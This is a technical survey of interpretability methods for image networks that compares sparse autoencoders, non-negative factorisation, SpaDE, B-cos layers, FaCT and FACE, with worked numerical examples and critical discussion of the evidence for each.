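The large gains on questions about orientation may be partly due to the set-up. An equivariant SAE's coefficients are supposed to be the same for every orientation, so the information about orientation has to come from the factor Mᵖ, where p is the number of quarter turns. The researchers rotated the images themselves, so they knew p. If they supplied its true value, that would have provided much of the information needed to answer these questions, and an ordinary SAE would not have been given it. The advantage was much smaller on the question about shape alone, which doesn't depend on orientation.

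This difficulty doesn't arise with the galaxies and blood cells, because their labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the SAE's coefficients. The equivariant SAEs still did best. On the galaxies, with enough features, their probes even matched probes trained directly on the network's activations. The latent loss gave the weakest equivariant SAE on the galaxies but the strongest on the blood cells.

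The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations of the two autoencoders better than ordinary SAEs of the same size, but did worse on the vision transformer, the galaxies and the blood cells. Erdogan and Lucic take this as a warning against judging SAEs by their reconstructions, which seems right if the goal is to find useful features. Poor reconstruction matters more if the goal is to learn how the network computes its output. The probes don't show that the network uses the features, and the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct still goes on to the next layer, where it may affect the output.

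### Where the rotation regularities come from

None of the five networks has an architecture that guarantees how it responds to rotation. The fully connected autoencoder had the highest R², though its architecture doesn't even encode which pixels are neighbours. Both autoencoders had trained on randomly rotated images. Galaxies and blood cells have no right way up, so their images show every orientation anyway. The vision transformer had trained only on ordinary photographs.

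Other experiments also suggest that training affects a network's symmetries. When Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled images, the invariance score of the deepest layer was about 0.41, compared with 0.28 without these changes. The equivariance score in the deeper layers also rose, from about 0.45 to 0.62. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) found in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* that using convolutions in the architecture increases learned equivariance, as do augmenting the data and reducing the model's capacity.

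Equivariant SAEs thus respect a regularity of the data and the trained network more than one of the architecture. The architecture alone would have given a designer no reason to include rotation in the explainer. It would also have been a poor guide to how much M had to change the activations. Of the two vision transformers in the table, rotating an image hardly changes the activations of the one trained on ordinary photographs, but it changes those of the one trained on blood cells a good deal more.

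## Matching the way the network stores concepts

Equivariant SAEs let a dictionary entry rotate when the image rotates, but they still treat each concept as a direction in activation space. Every extraction method needs some assumption like this about the shape of a concept, because the activations alone don't determine it. If the factorisation A ≈ ZD fits the activations well, then (ZR)(R⁻¹D) fits them equally well for any invertible matrix R, with different directions in the dictionary. Only a constraint on Z or D can exclude these alternatives, so the constraint partly determines which concepts the user sees. If the constraint doesn't match how the network stores concepts, the user may see concepts that the network doesn't have.

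### Non-negative concepts and signed activations

In *CRAFT* (2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues take crops from the images that a network assigns to one class, enlarge them to the full input size and run them through the network. They then factorise the resulting activations into non-negative factors. In a convolutional network, they average the activations over all positions before factorising them, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as one concept.

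The method assumes that activations are never negative, which holds for any layer that ends in ReLU. For such layers, the constraint is useful because concepts can only add up and never cancel, so each image becomes a sum of parts. When a ResNet-50 misclassified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, CRAFT traced the error to the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants when they clear snow.

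Now suppose a layer produces the activation vector (2, −1). Adding non-negative multiples of non-negative vectors never gives a negative number, so CRAFT's closest approximation is (2, 0), which loses the second number. Adding 1 to every activation would turn the vector into (3, 0), but it would also turn (0, 0) into (1, 1), so an image that activated neither channel would seem to contain something. Splitting each channel into a positive and a negative part gives (2, 0, 0, 1), which keeps the information but treats a channel's positive and negative directions as unrelated.

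Patch tokens have signed activations like these because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total and nothing removes the negative values. The signs also seem to carry meaning. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Their SAE's dictionary contained pairs of entries that point in almost opposite directions and stand for opposed patterns, such as white shirts and black shirts. CRAFT could not have produced such a pair, because two non-negative vectors cannot point in opposite directions. An SAE can, because it forbids negative numbers only in Z, so the vector (2, −1) can be one of its dictionary entries.

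This mismatch has little to do with whether a network uses convolution or attention. ConvNeXt, for example, is convolutional, but its activation function is smoother than ReLU and lets small negative values through. A user can tell whether CRAFT suits a layer by checking for negative activations.

### What a sparse autoencoder can separate

SAEs have constraints too, although they are harder to see. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, locate them in the encoder. For an activation vector x, the encoder first computes a list of scores, v = Wᵀx + b, with one score for each dictionary entry. It then applies a non-linear function g. In the common types of SAE, g is a projection or is built from projections, where a projection returns the point of some set S that lies closest to v:

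g(v) = argmin ‖π − v‖², over all π in S

In a ReLU SAE, S contains all vectors without negative numbers. In a TopK SAE, the vectors in S must also have at most k non-zero numbers. For the scores (2, −1, 0.5), the ReLU SAE returns (2, 0, 0.5), and a TopK SAE with k = 1 returns (2, 0, 0). A JumpReLU SAE sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Hindupur and colleagues describe this as a combination of ReLU and a projection onto zeros and ones.

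The choice of g determines the set of activations for which an entry is switched on, and therefore the concepts it can pick out:

| SAE | Where one entry is on | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
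| TopK | a group of pyramids with their tips at one point | concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

The first two rows follow from the formula for the score. An entry with weights w is on when its score, w·x + b, exceeds a threshold, and the points where the score equals the threshold form a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, an entry is on only if its score is among the k highest. Leaving b aside, doubling x doubles every score and keeps their order, so the same entries stay on. The SAE therefore can't separate two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin.

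The assumption about dimensions comes from the fixed k. Suppose brightness lies on a line in activation space, hue fills a plane, and a TopK SAE has k = 1. One entry can reproduce every point on the brightness line. If the hue plane has one entry along each axis, the SAE reconstructs the point (3, 4) as (0, 4), losing 36% of its squared length (9 of 25). With eight entries spaced 45 degrees apart, no point loses more than 15%, but the user sees eight concepts where the network has one property.

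Setting k = 2 solves the problem for hue if the dictionary has an entry for each half of each axis. Brightness, however, needs only one entry. The second slot can stay empty if no other score is positive, but in a large dictionary one usually is, and training tends to use the slot to reduce error slightly. The user may then see a second "brightness" concept that means nothing. A ReLU SAE can avoid both problems because the number of active entries can vary between activations.

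### SpaDE and its results

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that drops both assumptions, the flat boundary and the fixed number of active entries. Each entry has a prototype Wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the distance from x to every prototype:

z = Sparsemax(−λd), with dᵢ = ‖x − Wᵢ‖²

Sparsemax is the projection onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1, and λ controls how strongly the encoder favours the nearest prototypes. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 1, 1.5 and 4 to three prototypes, z is (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the first squared distance shrinks to 0.2, z becomes (1, 0, 0), so the number of active entries varies. The encoder can also separate two concepts that lie in the same direction, because it uses distances.

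The first test used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin but not the ones near it. The best entries of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 score of 1 for a separable cluster and at most 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, though it needlessly split one cluster into two.

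In the second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs adjusted the number of active entries at least somewhat.

For the test on images, the researchers trained SAEs with 200 entries on DINOv2's activations for ten classes of photographs. SpaDE's entries best matched single classes, with a perfect F1 score for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Entries for different classes were often active together in the other SAEs, but only for certain pairs in SpaDE.

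These figures measure agreement with class labels and don't show that DINOv2 uses the entries. The classes are also mutually exclusive, unlike concepts such as "striped" and "furry", which can occur in the same image. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test overlapping concepts. The dictionary was much smaller than usual, with 200 entries for a layer of 768 dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that researchers should fit the SAE to the way a model arranges its concepts. They tested only transformers, so their results don't show whether a different SAE would suit a convolutional network better, and don't yet give a reason to fit the SAE to the architecture.

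Scoring single entries may also make ReLU SAEs look worse than they are. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider what several entries can do together. If one concept fills a disc and another forms a ring around it, separating the disc from the ring takes several flat boundaries, one from each entry, and the disc is the region where all those entries are on. The ring can't be isolated this way, because any region enclosed by flat boundaries is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a convex region that contains the whole ring also contains the disc.

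They prove that a finite group of ReLU entries can pick out a concept exactly if its convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains it) contains no points that belong only to other concepts, and no points that these approach arbitrarily closely. This guarantees that suitable entries exist, but training may not find them.

### Concepts that form curves

Shapes like the line, the plane and the ring also occur in real networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports smooth shapes, or manifolds, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B for many concepts whose values form a series. The days of the week lie on a loop, and colours form a curved surface. The model also seems to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", its output probabilities changed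 smoothly. An overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, *the world inside neural networks*, cites work that found similar structures in image models, with colours arranged on smooth surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness.

An SAE can represent a loop in two tidy ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small group of entries spans the plane that contains the loop. The same entries are active for every day of the week, and only their amounts change. In tiling, each entry covers a short stretch of the loop, so one fires around Wednesday and another around Saturday.

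In practice, they found a mixture they call dilution, in which several redundant entries cover some stretches and other stretches are divided more finely than necessary. In synthetic data with known shapes, an SAE with 512 entries came closest to capture when about four were active at a time. With fewer active, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of entries, and with more, many redundant entries fired for each point.

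A diluted SAE can still reconstruct the activations well, so the shape is not lost. But the user reads the dictionary one entry at a time, and a list with "midweek", "Wednesday" and "around the weekend" has no entry for the day of the week, although the model appears to use that variable. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of entries that tend to fire together or rarely fire at the same time. On the synthetic data, these groups matched the true shapes. Similar directions alone don't reliably show which entries belong together.

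Dilution may also explain some of the instability that Rocchi and colleagues report in SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same loop at different places without either dictionary being wrong. Someone comparing the SAE concepts of two networks could easily mistake two ways of dividing the same shape for a difference between the networks.

### Attention and convex combinations

Attention may give a transformer's activations a shape of their own. A head, one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer, computes a vector called a value from every token. It then updates each token with a weighted average of the values:

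y = Σ αᵢvᵢ

The weights αᵢ are never negative and sum to 1, so y lies in the convex hull of the values. The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results. If one head can produce any point in one region and another head any point in a second region, the layer can produce every sum of a point from each, a set called the Minkowski sum.

For example, suppose the values of one head are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and those of another are (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first head can reach every point on a horizontal line of length 2, and the second every point on a vertical line of length 1. Together they can reach every point in a rectangle. The first might place an object between "left" and "right", and the second between "near" and "far".

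Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that tokens in general have this structure. Each token would be the sum of a few mixtures, each between landmarks of one kind. A token for a fluffy brown rabbit, for example, would combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of colours and a mixture of textures. A concept would then be a landmark, or the region around it, rather than a direction. Pushing an activation along a concept's vector would strengthen the concept only until the activation reached the landmark, whereas on the usual view a bigger push always gives more of the concept. Pushing past the landmark would produce an activation that no real image would.

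The evidence from DINOv2 is suggestive. Ten landmarks, each a mixture of real tokens, reconstructed an image's tokens about as well as an SAE did. But each image had its own landmarks, while an SAE has to use one dictionary for all images, so the comparison is not quite even.

Fel and colleagues also found that a straight line from one token to another soon leaves the area where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. They count this in favour of their hypothesis, but it fits poorly with the simplest version, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and the straight line should therefore stay inside it. The result makes sense if different tokens draw on different sets of landmarks, which the hypothesis allows, or if real tokens fill only part of the region. They describe their evidence as preliminary and say that other geometries could also produce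 it.

The link to the architecture is weaker than the attention formula suggests. The proof covers what the attention heads add to a token, but not what the token already contained or what the small per-token network adds afterwards. The values also depend on the image, so the landmarks can move between images, whereas a dictionary of concepts needs fixed landmarks.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the landmarks can't be identified from one layer's activations alone. The rectangle could also come from a single head with four values, one at each corner, in which case the network would have four alternative concepts, such as "near left" and "far right", instead of two independent scales. The set of possible activations is the same in both cases. Fel and colleagues prove that Minkowski sums generally have many decompositions, so no extractor that reads only this layer's output is guaranteed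 to find the right one.

In the example, the attention weights would show whether one head or two did the computation. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend that extractors also use attention weights and earlier layers. This is a good argument for an architecture-aware explainer, since a method that treats every layer as a plain table of numbers discards the information that distinguishes the two cases.

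### Register tokens and misplaced concepts

The version of DINOv2 in these experiments represents an image by 261 tokens, made up of 256 patch tokens, one class token and four registers. Registers are extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and give the network room for global information. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on all of these token types, using 1.4 million images and allowing eight active entries per token.

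Hundreds of entries fired only on registers and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting style, motion blur and lens distortion. Only one entry fired exclusively on the class token, and it fired for every image. A concept explainer that reads only patch tokens, or only the class token, would miss everything this network stores only in its registers. Standard convolutional networks have no registers, so a method developed on such networks gives its users no reason to examine registers.

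For several classes, one of the three most important concepts in the patch tokens was unexpectedly active everywhere except on the object. For "rabbit", this concept was active on the grass around the animal and stopped being active when the researchers masked the rabbit. It appears to mean "there is a rabbit, but not here". A heatmap of this concept would highlight the grass, and a user would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on the background, because they would assume that a patch token describes its own square of the image.

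Three other entries fired across the whole dataset and recorded whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Such widespread firing conflicts with the SAE's assumption that each concept is present only occasionally.

Architecture and training both contribute to these results. The network's designers supplied the registers, but the design does not assign motion blur to them.

### Neurons as concepts

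Before SAEs, researchers often looked for concepts in single neurons, which are the axes of the activation space. An axis is special only if the network treats it differently from other directions. Networks A and B, discussed earlier, have hidden units for overall brightness or for the two halves of an image. They don't treat their axes differently from other directions, because a linear output can undo any rotation of the hidden space.

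ReLU changes this because it acts on each number separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, the vector becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, a network with ReLU can't rotate its hidden space freely, and this can lead training to line concepts up with the axes.

But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and SAEs became the standard tool for finding these overlapping directions.

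Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes this history. The image network was the convolutional InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), and almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, with a single car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as superposition would predict.

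A famous neuron in the original network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The summary also mentions critics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue more generally that if one defines a concept as a set of examples, every neuron has a concept, and whether the neuron looks mixed depends on the words people have for those examples.

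For transformers, the recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but stresses that the number depends on what counts as one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

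Sparsity, one of the main arguments for SAEs, may not favour them either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE entries do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also describe neurons as sparse. In one of their tests, keeping only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model active for a given token raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

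That result came from a single model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, and an explanation that listed them all would be far too long to read.

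These results need not conflict with Fel, Wang and colleagues' finding that SAE directions in DINOv2 spread across many axes, because the two concern different places in a transformer. The neurons sit inside the small per-token networks, where a non-linear function acts on each number separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Fel, Wang and colleagues took their tokens from that running total, where a neuron's fixed vector can point in any direction.

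Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division, with superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. This is partly because overlapping concepts interfere with each other, and the interference would be too great if every part of the network stored concepts this way. The running total also has a much greater need to compress. If this is right, a single transformer needs different extractors at different points, and an explainer would have to take into account which part it reads as well as the type of network. No one has yet shown whether the neurons of vision transformers are as orderly as those of language models.

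### Architecture, data or training objective

Some of the geometry comes from the architecture. A layer that ends in ReLU has no negative outputs, whatever its training data. In Cammarata's experiment, changing the architecture while keeping size and data fixed made a nearly unreadable layer readable. The experiment measured how easily a person can interpret a neuron, so it is more direct evidence about readability than about the geometry that an SAE needs to match.

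Curved concepts probably come more from the data than from the architecture. Bhalla and colleagues build on work that traces these shapes to symmetries in the statistics of the training text. Days of the week recur in a cycle, so a model that learns which days resemble each other is likely to arrange them in a loop. This explanation would apply to other architectures too.

A third possible source of the landmarks in DINOv2 is its training objective. During training, the network compares whole images with about 128,000 learned prototypes, and masked patches with another set of the same size. Fel and colleagues recognise that this objective favours tokens that are mixtures of landmarks. A vision transformer trained to predict class labels has the same attention mechanism but no such prototypes, so its tokens might look quite different.

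An experiment could distinguish between the last two explanations by training a vision transformer and a convolutional network on the same images, each once with DINOv2's prototype-based objective and once with class labels. It would then measure how well a few landmarks reconstruct the activations of each of the four networks. If attention is responsible, the reconstructions should be good for both transformers. They should also be good for the convolutional network trained with DINOv2's objective if the objective is responsible.

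Until someone has done this, choosing an extractor is circular, because the right choice depends on how the network stores its concepts, and researchers use extractors to find that out. They can check some properties beforehand, such as the signs of the activations, which is easy. For concepts with labelled examples, they can also use a linear classifier to see whether a flat boundary separates them, and count the dimensions that each concept fills. Hindupur and colleagues counted these dimensions for parts of speech in a small language model and found that the number varied, which is evidence against using TopK there. But these checks don't cover the unlabelled concepts that an SAE is meant to find.

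Rocchi and colleagues use labelled concepts as a partial check on an SAE after it is trained. They train a concept bottleneck on human labels and test whether a few SAE entries, added with non-negative weights, reproduce its concept directions. They argue that if none of the expected concepts can be recovered, the whole dictionary is doubtful. A match is weaker evidence, because the labels cover only concepts people expected to find, and it provides little information about the thousands of entries that match no label.

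For those entries, it makes sense to fit several SAEs with different constraints to the same layer. A concept that appears under only one constraint may be a product of that constraint, so finding it under all of them is stronger evidence for it. The SAEs could still share a mistake, though. ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE all rebuild an activation by adding up dictionary entries, so comparing them doesn't test whether the network combines its concepts by addition.

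## Building concepts into the network or training an explainer to match it

SAEs, factorisations and concept vectors all depend on an assumption about how a trained network stores its concepts. To rely less on that assumption, some researchers change the network so that its output is, by design, a sum of concept contributions. Others leave the network unchanged and train a concept explainer to reproduce its outputs.

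### B-cos layers

Work on changing the network often starts from the B-cos layer, which *B-cos Networks* (2022) proposed as a replacement for the ordinary linear layer. An ordinary unit outputs the dot product of its weights w and its input x. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and shrinks the dot product when x and w point in different directions:

output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The designer chooses the number B, and B = 1 makes the unit linear. With w = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and B = 2, the dot product is 3 and the input has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 and the unit outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The output cannot exceed the input's length, here 5, and reaches it only if the input points exactly along the weights. Training a classifier to produce high scores for the right class therefore pulls the weights towards the patterns that identify the class.

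The output of 1.8 is also (0.6, 0) · (3, 4). The vector (0.6, 0) depends on the input, but for this one input it acts like a set of ordinary weights. Every layer has a matrix of such weights for a given image, and multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix for the whole network:

f(x) = W(x)x

The score for "zebra" is then an exact sum of each pixel's value multiplied by its entry in the zebra row of W(x). In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) removed the constant terms from the layers, because a constant can't be assigned to any pixel and the pixels' contributions would no longer add up to the full score. In some small residual networks that kept their constants, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the two most likely classes.

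The explanations were tested on grids of nine photographs, each of a different class. The score was the share of positive evidence for a class that fell on the photograph of that class. The B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations scored 90.2%, while integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on a conventional ResNet-50. The B-cos version was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the conventional one, but the loss was larger for some other designs, up to 5.0 points for a small ConvNeXt.

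### Exact sums that explain nothing

An explanation can add up exactly to the network's score and still explain little. If a network gives an image a zebra score of 12 and some pixel has the value 3, a weight of 4 on that pixel and 0 on all the others reproduces the score. An ordinary ReLU network without bias terms also has, for every image, a matrix that reproduces its output exactly, because ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, but people can seldom make sense of that matrix.

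*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes a more realistic failure. In its networks, the prediction is exactly the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by a coefficient that the network computes. In one version, a simple fully connected layer produced the coefficients. It classified artificial images of shapes very accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The network had apparently computed the answer early on and used the coefficients only to pass it along. Versions that produced the coefficients with convolution-like layers did much better at this, although they were trained on the same task. Here an architectural bias towards spatial structure, rather than the exact sum, made the explanation meaningful.

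*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, argues that B-cos sums have content "beyond formal exactness" because a unit responds strongly only when its input resembles its weights. This rules out the one-pixel explanation of the zebra score, but it doesn't ensure that a person will find the explanation sensible. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks had learned to use the edges of the picture to raise the scores of all classes, and the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges. The researchers changed the training targets so that the network had to find positive evidence for the right class, and left the explanation method alone. That seems the right choice, since a method that hid the edges would have been less faithful.

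### The same method on convolution and attention

B-cos layers also work in transformers. For a given image, the attention weights are fixed numbers, so self-attention is already a matrix multiplication and fits into W(x) unchanged. Position embeddings don't come from the pixels, so the sum of pixel contributions leaves out their effect on the score, whereas in a convolutional B-cos network the sum is complete. Böhle and colleagues report that this omission did not make the explanations harder to interpret.

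They also tried transformers with a convolutional stem, in which four convolutional layers process the image before the first attention layer. The table compares both kinds on grids of four photographs. Changes in accuracy are relative to a conventional network of the same design.

| Size | Change in accuracy, plain (points) | Change in accuracy, with stem (points) | Evidence on the right photograph, plain (%) | Evidence on the right photograph, with stem (%) |
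|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | −10.3 | −5.3 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| Small | −5.2 | −1.2 | 72.1 | 87.4 |
| Base | −0.9 | +0.3 | 74.6 | 86.5 |
| Large | −0.7 | −0.1 | 74.0 | 87.3 |

The stem raised the share of well-placed evidence by 12 to 17 points at every size, and the explanations also changed less when the image shifted by a few pixels. The explanation method was the same in both columns and followed each network's own computation, so the plain transformers' lower scores probably reflect how those networks use the image. Someone who saw only the scores could easily blame the explainer instead and add convolution to it, as ASCENT-ViT does in its concept head. The explanations would then look better but describe the plain transformer less accurately.

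### FaCT: from pixels to concepts to scores

A B-cos explanation shows which pixels mattered but not which concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds concepts by inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a trained B-cos network. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the class score depends only on the concepts. This removes the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which can still influence the output when the SAE is a separate tool.

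Because the later layers are B-cos layers, the score for a class is a sum of concept activations, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the image. Suppose that in one photograph "wheel" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5, and "yellow" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. If no other concept is active, the score for "school bus" is 6 + 1 = 7. The earlier layers are also B-cos layers, so the activation of "wheel" is itself a sum over pixels. This only works if the SAE has no constant terms, so the researchers removed them from its encoder and decoder. They can also measure how much one concept contributes to another. In one image of a school bus, an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

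In the transformers of Böhle and colleagues, position embeddings enter before the first attention layer, and FaCT's SAEs come after later attention layers. The sum from concepts to class score should therefore remain complete, but the sum from pixels to concepts would omit the embeddings' contribution.

The researchers built FaCT versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a small vision transformer with a convolutional stem. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with between 8 and 64 active at each position. At every layer reported in their main comparison, ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3% relative to the B-cos network. The B-cos network may itself be less accurate than a conventional one. In Böhle and colleagues' experiments, the B-cos version of the small transformer with a stem was 1.2 points less accurate than the conventional version.

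### Measuring the consistency of a concept

A concept called "wheel" should respond to wheels in every image where it is active. Earlier tests compared concepts with regions that people had marked, but nobody marks ship masts or the white stripe on a dog's face. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead use DINOv2, the vision transformer trained without labels, as the judge. For each image I, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that contributed to the concept, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more. The result is a vector E(I). The consistency of the concept is

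Σ S(I) · S(J) · cos(E(I), E(J))

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images and S(I) is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image I. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus that of a random one. Subtracting the random score matters when a method looks for concepts within one class, because pictures of the same class resemble each other anyway. A random concept scored 0.40 within a class and almost zero across all classes.

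In the last block of the ResNet-50, the C²-score was 0.09 for the channels of the original B-cos network and 0.37 for FaCT's concepts. In the third of the DenseNet's four blocks, it rose from 0.11 to 0.39. These gains are large, but the scores are hard to interpret. The formula leaves out the comparison of an image with itself, so a concept that gets 90% of its activation from one image scores below 0.2 however well the images match. Some low scores may therefore reflect uneven activation more than inconsistent meaning. The score also depends on DINOv2's patch tokens, which can carry information about other parts of the image, as with the "rabbit, but not here" concept on the grass. Two regions may therefore have similar tokens because of what surrounds them.

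People's ratings give the score some support. In one study, 38 volunteers each rated the interpretability of a sample of concepts from 1 to 5. Each volunteer's ratings correlated positively with consistency, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts and 60 channels from a B-cos DenseNet, and the volunteers found the FaCT concepts much easier to interpret.

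It also tested whether showing which pixels activated a concept helps. Some participants saw the ten images that activated the concept most, while others saw the same images with those pixels highlighted. For concepts in early layers, highlighting raised the rating by about half a point. However, the published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

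The C²-score and the ratings both measure plausibility, or whether a concept makes sense. The evidence for faithfulness comes from the exact sums and from a deletion test, in which the researchers removed concepts in order of importance and tracked the class score. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, a measure that switches random sets of concepts on and off. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that the researchers had to estimate the indices from 4 sampling designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32. Even with 4 designs, each image took more than 32,000 runs of the network.

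In early layers, accuracy collapsed after the removal of only a few concepts, all of which were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the SAE needs for every reconstruction. An ordinary SAE could store this average as a constant, but FaCT's SAE has no constants, so it seems to have learned some "concepts" that do the same job, much as the B-cos networks used the edges of the picture. When these concepts were protected from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but it still fell most steeply when concepts were removed according to FaCT's contributions.

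### A different network, and weights that move

FaCT explains a network that was built to be explained. As with concept bottlenecks, this matters only to someone who wants to understand a network already in use. A replacement with similar accuracy would not help that person much. If the original network is right on 76% of images and the replacement on 73%, they may disagree on as few as 3% of images or as many as 51%, depending on how many mistakes they share. Even two networks that agree on every image can have different hidden units, as in the earlier example of networks A and B.

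Lobet and Chiaromonte think this objection applies in reverse. They argue that most networks have no built-in attributions to discover, so any explanation produced afterwards is a rationalisation. That is a fair point about dividing credit among pixels, where several divisions can be equally defensible. But it goes too far as a claim about how networks work, because an engineer can switch off a hidden unit in any network and observe the effect. That effect is a fact about the network, whether or not anyone designed the network to be explained.

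The same kind of experiment shows a limit of exact sums, which can assign no contribution to a concept whose removal changes the output. Suppose the two inputs to the earlier B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) are the activations of "stripes" and "grass". For the input (3, 4), the output is 1.8, and the sum assigns all of it to stripes and none to grass. Removing grass changes the input to (3, 0), which lies exactly along the weights, and raises the output by two thirds, to 3.

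The arithmetic is correct. The weight was 0.6 because grass was present, and it changed to 1 when the grass disappeared. A FaCT contribution therefore correctly describes how the score adds up with the weights fixed at their values for this image, but it need not predict what the score would be without the concept. The deletion results suggest that the contributions usually rank concepts sensibly, but testing their size would require removing one concept at a time and comparing each change in the score with the contribution. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the network stops using "grass" needs the change in the score rather than the contribution.

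### FACE: concepts that preserve the prediction

If the network can't be replaced, the alternative is to make a generic explainer agree with it. Ordinary factorisation doesn't do this, because it counts equal-sized errors in the activations equally, whatever their effect on the class score. Suppose a layer outputs (5, 5) and the class score is ten times the first number. The reconstructions (4.8, 5) and (5, 4.8) have the same error, but the first lowers the score by 2 and the second leaves it unchanged.

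Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that the problem can be severe. They took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions and ran the last part of the network again. For images of trains, only 40% of the answers were still right. Their own method keeps CRAFT's non-negative factorisation A ≈ ZD but adds the network's predictions to what it minimises:

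½‖A − ZD‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(ZD))

Here h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, followed by the step that turns scores into probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ balances reconstructing the activations against preserving the predictions. With this extra term, all the reconstructed images in that experiment kept their correct labels.

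The main comparison used 25 concepts per class, two convolutional networks and three collections of photographs. In the deletion test, a higher score means accuracy fell faster as the most important concepts were removed.

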